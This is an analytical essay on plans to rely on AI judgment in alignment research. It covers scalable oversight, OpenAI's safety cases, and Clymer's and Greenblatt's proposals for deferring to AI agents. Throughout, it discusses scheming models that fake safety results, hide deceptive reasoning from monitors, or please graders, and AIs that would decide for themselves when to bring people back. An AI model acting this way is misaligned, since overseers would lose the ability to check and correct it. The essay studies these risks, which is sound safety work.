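Some people expect that training models on enough checkable tasks will eventually give them good judgment on tasks that can't be checked. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for this idea. One argument for it is that models have become good at writing even though nobody can define good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing when they read it, so developers have been able to train for it directly. Progress in writing is therefore weak evidence of how models will do on tasks where people's judgment is unreliable.

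To find out whether a skill has carried over, people need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a way to grade the harder task. Carlsmith hopes automated researchers will help develop such a theory. Scalable oversight, the second alternative, is meant to provide a way to grade the harder task.

Most methods of scalable oversight split a hard question into easier ones. This works best for a deductive argument, in which the conclusion is true if the premises are true and every step is valid. In a debate between two AIs, a human judge may only have to examine the one step on which they disagree. Geoffrey Irving, one of the four authors who criticize this method, helped invent it.

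When people split up a safety assessment, however, some parts still require judgment. For example, experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to Agent N+1, even after the AIs have debated it. Splitting the assessment still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but we don't yet know whether this is true of alignment research.

People then have to combine the pieces into an overall assessment. Suppose a judge correctly decides that each of two tests has a 70% chance of exposing a schemer. If both tests expose the same schemers, the chance that at least one of them exposes a schemer is still 70%. If the tests are independent, it is 91%, and if each exposes every schemer that the other misses, it is 100%. So the judge can be right about each test and still not know how good the two are together. According to Bowkis and colleagues,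 no existing method solves this problem satisfactorily.

Simpler improvements, such as choosing better judges or having experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's, would probably help, but the institute doubts that these would be enough.

### Research that might help

Most of the experiments that Bowkis and colleagues propose need questions that are hard for the participants but have known answers. One source they suggest is questions that are hard for a non-specialist but easy for an expert, who can then grade the results. The other is research finished after an agent's training data ends, as in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues.

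With such questions, researchers could test whether non-experts working with agents reach the right conclusions, and which ways of organising the team work best. They could also give an agent the notes, meeting records and code from a real project and see how well it continues the work compared with people. To study how skills transfer, they could use older models, because more research has appeared since their training cutoff.

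One proposal to address the aggregation problem directly is to ask agents to predict sets of events that tend to occur together, which would show whether they account for the connections. Researchers might use election results in neighbouring regions, since a forecaster who treats each region as independent will be far too confident about the total.

Another approach is to replace a huge collection of papers with a few new ones, which Bowkis and colleagues call compactification. An agent would design a few studies to capture the collection's findings. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The better its predictions, the higher the new studies would score. People could then read everything that mattered, and there would be fewer correlations to untangle. But the score measures agreement with the original papers, so if the originals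 all share a false assumption, the new studies could score well by repeating it.

They also want a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with agents' help, tries to find them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar blind test of whether safety researchers notice faults planted in a model's work, since researchers who miss fairly simple faults are unlikely to find subtle ones. Its author has since concluded that the research plan mostly doesn't work in its present form, although something like it might. In an earlier study by Marks and colleagues, several teams looked for what was wrong with a model that someone had tampered with.

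### Leike's reply and the human comparison

In the comments on his January 2026 post, Leike replied to the commenter who had warned that copies of one model may make the same mistakes. The commenter is presumably Jacob Pfau, one of the paper's authors, since another reader calls him Pfau. Leike agreed that shared mistakes were worth worrying about. He expected a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. He said that when people found a shared error, they could change the agents' instructions to avoid it.

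This is a good answer for errors that people can recognise. If reviewers notice that agents keep giving test files revealing names, they can tell the agents to stop. It is a weaker answer for the ten studies, because the reviewers may share the assumption that makes the results misleading, in which case reading the important papers carefully would not expose it.

The commenter also said that research requires judgment throughout, and Leike replied that most of these judgment calls probably don't matter much. This is likely true, since how an agent arranges a graph, for example, rarely makes a difference. But the argument by Bowkis and colleagues holds even if only a few judgment calls matter, and in the worked example a single one accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk.

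Leike added that an automated researcher at human level doesn't need much better judgment than people have, so developers can train it on data from human alignment researchers. He did not claim to know how to go much beyond that level, and left the automated researcher to work that out. The commenter was more worried that agents would develop good judgment that they could not explain. Experienced scientists can't fully explain their sense of which projects will succeed, and an agent that produces many papers' worth of work in a week could acquire a great deal of this kind of judgment. People would then have to rely on that judgment to guide the research or accept much slower progress.

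Leike's view is closer to that of Bowkis and colleagues than this exchange suggests. He said that getting models to do better work on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weak points and that there had been little progress on it. Bowkis and colleagues cite him for this view and thank him for reviewing or discussing their paper.

Another reply is that human research has most of these faults. People also repeat one another's assumptions, write to please reviewers and produce more than anyone can read. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, and say only that AI research that has passed human review could contain more errors than human research. They report no experiment that compares the two. Checking an AI also has some advantages over checking a colleague, because people can rerun an agent from the same point with different instructions or read a log of everything it did.

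This reply weakens the case against automating the research, but it does much less to support the overall safety assessment. Even if people did all of the studies themselves, they would still have to decide what the proxies measure and how much the studies depend on one another, and they could not check the answer before deploying the system.

Chen and colleagues reply that they used a benchmark, rather than a person's judgment, to determine whether their fixes worked. This reply has a similar limit, because it applies to only one method and one alignment failure at a time. No benchmark exists to test whether a system with ten good benchmark scores is safe overall.

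### OpenAI's safety cases

On 28 September 2026, four months after Bowkis and colleagues published their argument, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to write something close to an overall safety assessment before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new and unexpected behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

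The executive in charge of the training run is accountable for its safety case. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, this responsibility would count in the executive's performance review. Several senior people, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then examine the case, and any of them could stop the run.

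The extra vetoes add little protection if everyone who holds one shares the same false assumption. The guidelines also ask for dissents written as "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that the run has gone wrong and try to explain why. This seems more likely to reveal a hidden assumption, because it is somebody's job to look for one.

AI already does some of the work these cases would depend on. OpenAI recommends that both agents and people review the training data, and that automated graders score the model. It also wants developers to be able to trace everything a misaligned model was later used for, such as producing data or grading other models, so that they can undo the effects. This would help with one source of correlated error if someone discovers that the model was misaligned.

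thezvi thinks that OpenAI should do everything on its list, and that even then the result would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff too, so that the power to stop a run does not sit at one level of management. He also worries about the guidelines' reliance on enumerating the remaining risks.

By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases in practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI may take these decisions to its Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

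OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims that they will examine:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
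- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- People or monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These four pieces of evidence are not independent. A model that could hide its reasoning would be more likely to produce favorable evidence for the second and third claims, whether or not it was safe. The fourth claim is nearly the assumption those two share, so the worked example recommends examining it separately.

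Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

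## Clymer's and Redwood Research's plans to rely on AI judgment

Bowkis and colleagues warn that people may end up accepting AI conclusions they cannot evaluate. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expect this to happen eventually, and have tried to work out what people should establish first. Clymer described his plan in two posts in February 2025, and Redwood Research published Greenblatt's on 12 February 2026.

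### Passing the buck

Clymer says that his goal as a safety researcher is to put himself out of a job. He expects AI to take over the research gradually, until the developer has "passed the buck" to AI. By this he means that AI agents do most of the company's software research and human oversight no longer has much effect on safety.

A company could come to defer to AI judgment without deciding to. Clymer imagines agents that complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours, for a daily total of about twenty working years of research. A supervisor approving all of it in an eight-hour shift would have about three seconds for each task. She could still refuse approval, but she would not know if the agents had faked a safety result.

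Clymer ultimately wants safe superintelligence, but he thinks people should leave most of the work on it to AI. Weaker systems are easier to evaluate, so people have a better chance of making them behave as intended. One objection is that the AI may have only a few months for the hardest part of the problem, whereas people can start preparing now. Clymer replies that an AI working ten times as fast as people would do five years' work in six months. It could also experiment on the systems it needed to align, which do not exist yet. He accepts that progress might still be too fast for the AI to keep up, and wants some people to prepare for that case.

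The developer could ask the AI to do all the remaining work of making superintelligence safe, or only to build a somewhat more capable successor that would continue the work. The developer could also ask the AI whether people should trust it with either job. Clymer points out that even if the AI giving this advice is honest and has excellent judgment, the developer doesn't know what it ought to have considered. He would like developers to combine these approaches.

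### Better than the people it replaces

Clymer tries to show only that deferring to AI can be safer than keeping people in charge, not that it is safe. Human overseers make mistakes too, and some might leak secrets or tamper with training data. He thinks a developer should hand over a job if the AI is more capable and more trustworthy than the people who would otherwise do it.

The AI has to be more capable at everything relevant to the job, including anticipating threats and noticing where it might be wrong. Clymer would test this much as a company assesses job candidates. Researchers would question the AI, work alongside it for several months and give it some very long projects, though only a few because they are expensive. For example, researchers could remove the safety research of 2024 from the AI's training data and see whether it made the same discoveries.

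Clymer calls an AI trustworthy if its behaviour in tests is a good guide to how safely it will behave on the job. He argues that safe behaviour usually carries over from one task to a similar one. It would be odd for an AI that has behaved well on similar work to start behaving very differently, unless somebody had tampered with it or it had been faking good behaviour.

But the job may involve years of research, and a realistic test of that would take almost as much work as the job itself. Clymer therefore wants the agents to extend the tests themselves. People would establish that the agents were safe on their first tasks, and the agents would then check one another as the tasks became harder. If they kept one another safe at each step as well as people would have, they would still be no worse than people at the end. This argument requires that the agents do not all go wrong together, and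 it leaves open the possibility that people would have failed too.

One commenter on this plan imagined putting a kind and well-behaved musician in charge of the economy. She might do great damage even though her kindness was real, because the new job needs skills she never had to show. Clymer replied that developers would have to test for those skills separately, which is reasonable if they know which skills the job needs. The commenter thought one of them was judging new moral problems. Clymer did not expect the AI agents to need this skill, since they would be following instructions, but the commenter pointed out that agents in charge of building their successors would still have to make decisions.

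### A parliament of advisers

Yudkowsky asked Clymer how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to do better. In his example, set in 2020, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, wants an AI to tell it whether it believes in "AGI in 2050" only out of social conformity. The foundation trains the AI on the foundation's own material. Whenever the foundation runs a contest for criticism of its views, its judges give the prize to someone who says that AI is even less of a risk than the foundation thinks. An AI that learned from these judges would learn to reassure them. Other commenters said that the example was unfair to the foundation's real forecasts, but the problem Yudkowsky raised does not depend on those forecasts.

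Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, calls this objection "garbage-in, garbage-out" and attributes it to Wentworth as well as Yudkowsky. He answers that graders don't have to know the right conclusion if they can recognise a good way of looking for it. For instance, they would score agents on how they responded to evidence and whether they identified the important uncertainties.

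Graders might still reward agents for agreeing with them, so Clymer would choose questions on which graders have no strong opinions. He suggests asking how student loan policies will affect university enrolment rather than whether guns should be legal. Developers would train several agents in slightly different ways to form a "parliament of advisors". When developers had to decide whether to release a model, these agents would do the equivalent of many months of research and debate, then give a combined answer.

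Clymer doesn't expect this to remove all bias. A grader who has never thought about the minimum wage may still have a general view about how much governments should do. Developers could also train agents to imitate the most reasonable people of every political persuasion and have the agents debate at length. The advice would only have to be better than what people would have concluded on their own.

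To test this, Clymer would keep everything after 2020 out of the training data, then see whether the agents could forecast later events better than people can and whether they could discover the main results in major fields of research. He would check the forecasts against what actually happened, so an agent could not do well just by pleasing its graders. One commenter doubted the approach, because people would have to withhold a great deal of knowledge to stop an AI from telling original research apart from work they already knew how to grade. Without that knowledge, the AI might be useless for many kinds of research.

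Clymer also expects to learn a lot from talking to the agents. He imagines one convincing him that he is wrong about something, then telling him that there are twenty more things he is wrong about. Such conversations are weaker evidence than the forecasts, since an AI that was merely very persuasive might also get him to agree.

### Can graders recognise good reasoning?

A commenter on *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* objected that agents would learn to look as if they were reasoning well. Distinguishing careful reasoning from the appearance of it takes time and expertise, just as judging conclusions does. The commenter was worried about subtly flawed work that is hard to distinguish from good work. Clymer replied that agents trained to look for such flaws would find them, to the extent that people can identify them.

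That last condition limits the reply. Clymer's choice of neutral questions may also make grading harder, because someone with no opinion about student loans often knows little about them. She will not favour an agent for agreeing with her, but she may miss that it relied on a bad study. Economists would be more likely to notice, though they would also have more opinions. Developers could partly avoid this problem by using questions whose answers become known later and checking whether the reasoning graders liked led to better answers.

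Clymer's argument also requires agents that mostly try to do their jobs, as people do. Otherwise, an agent might learn more about the minimum wage than any economist and still tell politicians whatever suited their ideology. The commenter replied that there are many possibilities between an earnest worker and a schemer. An AI might not have settled goals, or might change them after thinking for a long time, as a lawyer might decide to become a monk. People are familiar with such changes in one another, but AIs might change in stranger ways than people do.

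Clymer answered that human institutions have coped with people's mixed motives, and that people would probably solve alignment if they had enough time. The commenter thought most groups of people given that task would eventually start doing something else.

### Faster research without deference

People can benefit from AI help without trusting an AI to replace them. One participant in the discussion of Clymer's post said that AIs could speed up safety work without being fully competitive with human researchers, but that they would need to be fully competitive for people to defer to them. AIs with no interesting ideas of their own might make safety research five to ten times as fast if they were cheap and fast enough and could reliably do machine-learning tasks that take a person a week.

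Another participant agreed that tools can help, as calculators did, but doubted that such tasks make up enough of the work. Suppose AI does 90% of the research, and people spend a tenth as long explaining the tasks and understanding the results as they would have spent doing the tasks themselves. Research then goes about five times as fast. If AI can do only half of the research, the work goes less than twice as fast.

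They disagreed more deeply about which research matters. The sceptic thought that solving alignment requires a deep understanding of intelligence and agency, and that this understanding will not come mainly from week-long experiments. If so, AI could speed up all the research that is easy to check and still make almost no progress on the main problem.

The first participant thought that people could reduce the danger without such an understanding, and that a huge amount of fairly ordinary research, done very well at the right time, might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. The sceptic considered this far too optimistic, because different lines of research would tend to fail together. The sceptic also asked why funders shouldn't spend a billion dollars on the research immediately if it was so valuable. The first participant replied that much of it would be easier with powerful AIs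 to experiment on, and that it was not very easy to verify or scale up.

This exchange does not rule out a developer using AI for experiments indefinitely while people decide what the results mean. Greenblatt begins his case for deferring by explaining why he thinks that arrangement will not last.

### Why people might stop checking

Greenblatt's post is mostly about full deference, in which AIs do nearly all the work and no safeguard could stop a badly misaligned one. People would keep the right to correct the AIs or shut them down, and to make the long-term decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the world. But the AIs would no longer need people to understand or approve most of what they did.

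Redwood Research argues that avoiding reliance on AI judgment will become increasingly uncompetitive. AIs about as capable as the best human experts might work more than thirty times as fast as people. After people deferred to them, perhaps 100,000 might work together for months at fifty times human speed. In three months, each could do more than twelve years of human work. Even if a human reviewer could check that work in a tenth of the time a person would need to do it, checking one AI's output would take 15 months. A rival that did not check could get far ahead in that time.

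Greenblatt thinks the problem is worst for conceptual work. If nobody can judge a long argument without learning everything behind it, checking a multi-year project might itself take years. People could keep some decisions, such as those about overall strategy, and leave the rest to AIs, but eventually people might be too slow to make even those decisions.

This makes deference unavoidable only if developers cannot slow down. Greenblatt says that more time would be much better, and that people could use a long pause to do the research themselves or to pursue other approaches, such as emulating human brains. He thinks developers may not get that time. If they are rushed, he thinks deferring is probably the best strategy available, although he does not argue for this in the post.

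### Defer early, to a barely capable AI

Greenblatt would defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to do safety research, put its results into practice and decide on strategy. This is because he expects more capable AIs to be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. They would also do more harm if someone stole or misused them. He suspects that beyond a certain point, extra ability makes an AI harder to trust even if it is not scheming.

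He doesn't think people need the extra speed either. Suppose people need four months to prepare for deferring, and the AIs then have to do work that would take people 20 months. AIs that work 20 times as fast will finish in a month. AIs that work 500 times as fast will finish in just over a day, but that only shortens the whole process from five months to about four. The first AIs could also spend a long time, by their standards, studying whether to defer to something more capable.

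Redwood Research worries that companies might put off handing decisions to AI, perhaps using safety as an excuse, while they continue to train more powerful models. They might do this because handing over decisions sounds more frightening than training a more powerful model.

The plan depends on finding a system that is good enough to defer to but not yet far more capable than people. Such a system might not exist. If being good enough required learning from a few examples as well as the best human experts do, the system could probably become superhuman very quickly by learning from much more data than any person sees. Greenblatt guesses that such efficient learning isn't required, but says that deferring looks considerably less attractive if he is wrong.

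Greenblatt wants AIs that are good at messy conceptual problems and have sound judgment where feedback is poor. AI companies won't necessarily develop these abilities first, because they have more reason to improve AI at programming and AI research. He would therefore work on both abilities deliberately.

He thinks judgment at the level of the best human experts is probably enough. One objection is that those experts disagree enormously about AI risk, so most of them must be wrong about something important. Greenblatt expects bad judgment within the range of thoughtful researchers to waste a lot of effort, perhaps making progress five times slower, but not to ruin the project. AIs could also combine several experts' ways of thinking. A commenter pointed out that the experts themselves act on their own views instead, and that a company that built such an AI might want it to share the company's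 views. Greenblatt called this a fair point.

### Preparing under supervision

Before deferring to AIs, people would use large amounts of supervised AI labour to prepare. AIs could run the experiments on how training affects behaviour, build training tasks that involve risky decisions, and look for better ways to grade difficult work. People could also treat the AIs' ordinary safety projects as tests, beginning with useful projects that posed no immediate danger and letting the AIs take on more as the results came in. While people still understood the work, they could use their judgments of it to train the AIs further.

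AI labour may not speed up this preparation as much as it speeds up other research. According to Redwood Research, designing good tests probably requires a lot of human labour and taste, which AIs cannot easily replace until they are nearly ready for people to defer to them. A company with thousands of capable agents could therefore still have to wait for a few people to decide what counts as a good test.

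Greenblatt proposes several kinds of test:

- **Research in another field.** The AI works from early ideas in a field such as string theory, without the later results, and experts see how far it gets.
- **Unpublished research.** Some organisations have never published their conceptual work on AI risk. Researchers could see whether an AI reproduces it or improves on it.
- **Forecasting without practice.** People give an AI that they have never trained to forecast a huge amount of computing power and ask it to forecast as well as it can. A good one might train a copy of itself for the purpose, then work out how far to trust the copy.
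- **Opportunities to cheat.** The AI gets an easy chance to earn a high score in a way that people would not want.

The forecasting test is useful because people can grade the AI's forecasts, and making them takes the kind of judgment people want the AI to have in unfamiliar situations. If they train the AI on forecasting, they learn less from the test about its judgment in other situations, because it may have learned only to forecast.

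### From tests to work nobody can check

Carlsmith's plan also relies on inferring how an AI will behave on uncheckable work from how it behaves on checkable work. Redwood Research suggests measuring how well that inference holds. Researchers would deliberately train an AI with poor supervision on short, easy tasks, then use their best supervision to judge it on longer and harder ones. They would repeat this while varying the amount of supervision and the length of the tasks, and ideally plot the results.

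Suppose an AI trained under poor supervision behaves well on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. Better supervision in training raises the figure for hard tasks to 80% and leaves the figure for easy tasks unchanged. This improvement shows that supervision matters a lot, so people should expect more trouble on tasks that even their best supervision can't cover. If the AI had behaved well on 93% of hard tasks under both levels of supervision, people would have some reason to expect similar behavior on those tasks.

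The trend may not hold for tasks that nobody can judge, because every point on the graph comes from a task that somebody could. Greenblatt also does not expect such clean measurements, and thinks people would have to make a best guess. He hopes they would understand why a training method works, which would give them a reason besides the graph to trust it.

He is less worried about the length of the work. If people planned to let AIs work for five months after deferring, they could first run a one-month trial. Each agent, working at fifty times human speed, would do more than four years of human work in the trial, and people would only have to extrapolate by a factor of five. Judging what the agents produced would be harder and might take people years. The trial would also have to leave out the most dangerous parts of the job, such as building a more powerful AI.

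Greenblatt thinks such tests would be informative enough to help people improve the AIs, but he does not expect them to provide a high level of assurance. He also assumes that people have separately dealt with everything that could make the tests very misleading, including scheming, tampering with the training data, and AIs behaving differently because they can tell they are being tested. Chen and colleagues were able to look for cheating in their agents' transcripts, but nobody has yet shown how to rule out scheming in a system like the one Greenblatt describes.

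Clymer makes much the same assumption. A commenter on his plan asked what he would do when he detected an AI reasoning deceptively. Training the AI not to do it might only teach it to hide the reasoning. Clymer suggested using one detection method in training and another to check whether the deceptive reasoning had stopped. The commenter doubted that people could tell whether they had fixed the AI or just lost the ability to detect the deception, and Clymer agreed that it would be tricky.

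### The basin

The AIs would not have to be perfect at first, because one of their jobs would be to make later AIs better aligned and wiser. Greenblatt describes AIs that are good enough to do this as being in a "Basin of Good Deference". Each generation would improve on the last, much as a ball inside a bowl rolls towards the bottom. Clymer uses the same image for his agents.

The number of flaws at the start and the rate of repair both matter. Suppose each generation inherits its predecessor's flaws, gains ten new ones from being more capable, and then fixes half of the total. However many flaws the first generation had, the number will settle at about ten. If each generation fixes only one flaw in twenty, the number will settle at about 190. But generations with more flaws would probably also be worse at finding them, so the number could grow with each generation if the first had enough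 of them.

Some flaws may be invisible to every generation of AIs. If one of the ten new flaws in each generation is invisible, 20 will have accumulated after 20 generations, however well the AIs fix the others. Correlated errors make this more likely, since each AI might learn its idea of good alignment from the one before. The basin therefore requires AIs that can recognise their own kind of mistake, and people can't easily test for this ability if they don't recognise such mistakes themselves.

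Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but isn't confident about how it works or how hard it is to reach. Staying in it could take almost no effort, or it could take ten times as much research as making the AIs more capable. AIs might be able to get themselves more time for this work, for example by helping to negotiate with rivals.

Greenblatt guesses that, given a good start and a lead of perhaps a month, AIs would have "a pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks. He says he is very uncertain how anyone would estimate the chance that deferring goes well.

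Greenblatt's estimate assumes a good start, so it is not the chance that the whole plan works. If a developer had a 50% chance of a good start, and AIs succeeded 90% of the time after a good start and 20% of the time otherwise, the plan would succeed 55% of the time. Greenblatt gives no figure for the chance of a good start, yet most of the hard problems are in achieving one, including scheming and tests whose results do not carry over.

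### Deferring in a rush

Redwood Research says that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks". If people had to do all the testing in a few months while AI was improving quickly, it would probably be a huge mess. Having a few years would make it much easier. People in a hurry would also understand their training methods less well, and Greenblatt relies on that understanding to keep them from choosing methods that merely do well on the tests.

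He proposes that people defer to an AI when their best guess is that deferring is better than the alternatives, rather than when the AI meets a fixed standard. An AI that was not good enough in a calm year might therefore be good enough in an emergency. If there were very little time left, he thinks it could make sense to defer even to AIs that were probably scheming. Deferring would then be the better of two terrible options, but that would not mean the AI was safe. This approach also gives companies a reason to exaggerate the emergency, since one that wanted to continue could claim that a less careful rival was about to overtake it.

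The company might not want good advice either. An AI with sound judgment might conclude that its developer had been reckless and tell the staff, which would give the company a reason to train it to be less frank. Greenblatt also imagines leaders who would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of an AI takeover, to a 20% chance with no such risk. They might ignore an AI that told them to slow down, and the company would then have taken on the danger of deferring without much of the benefit.

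### What people verify before they stop

Clymer and Greenblatt ask people to establish similar things, but they set the bar in different places.

| What people need to know | Clymer | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Is the AI capable enough? | It does better than the people it replaces at everything the job involves | It roughly matches top human experts, with people temporarily covering some of its weaknesses |
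| Does it reason well? | It forecasts well and rediscovers research missing from its training data | It does well on several kinds of test, including conceptual work it has not seen |
| Will it behave the same way later? | It is not faking, and its first tasks resemble the tests | Behaviour changes little as supervision gets weaker and tasks get harder |
| Will its successors be good? | Agents keep one another safe at least as well as people would | The first AIs are in the basin |
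| Is it time to defer? | The AI is more capable and more trustworthy than people | Deferring looks better than the alternatives in the time left |

As stated, Clymer's standard for ability is stricter, although he too allows that people could fill gaps in the AI's skills. People can also test it in a familiar way, by having researchers and AIs do the same work and seeing who does better. Greenblatt focuses more on effort. An AI could be capable of excellent conceptual research but not really try, because nobody had ever been able to reward it for trying. When a reader of Clymer's plan raised this problem, Clymer agreed that the AI would have to match human experts' abilities and also behave at least as safely as they do.

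Clymer suggests one more check before people defer to a new AI system. Supervised AI agents would research whether to trust the system, and people would review samples of that research. For each part of the argument they checked, the reviewers could ask whether the agents had considered a particular objection and have them point to the relevant records. If the agents had already considered every objection the reviewers raised, more human research would probably not change the answer. The check would only catch omissions that the reviewers could think of themselves.

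Greenblatt would have the AIs keep reassessing whether deferring to them was going well, and bring people back if that seemed better. But people would have stopped following most of the work by then, so the AIs would usually decide when to call them. If time were short enough, he might have the AIs continue even after something had gone wrong, because AIs that understood the situation might have a better chance of fixing it than people who had to catch up first.
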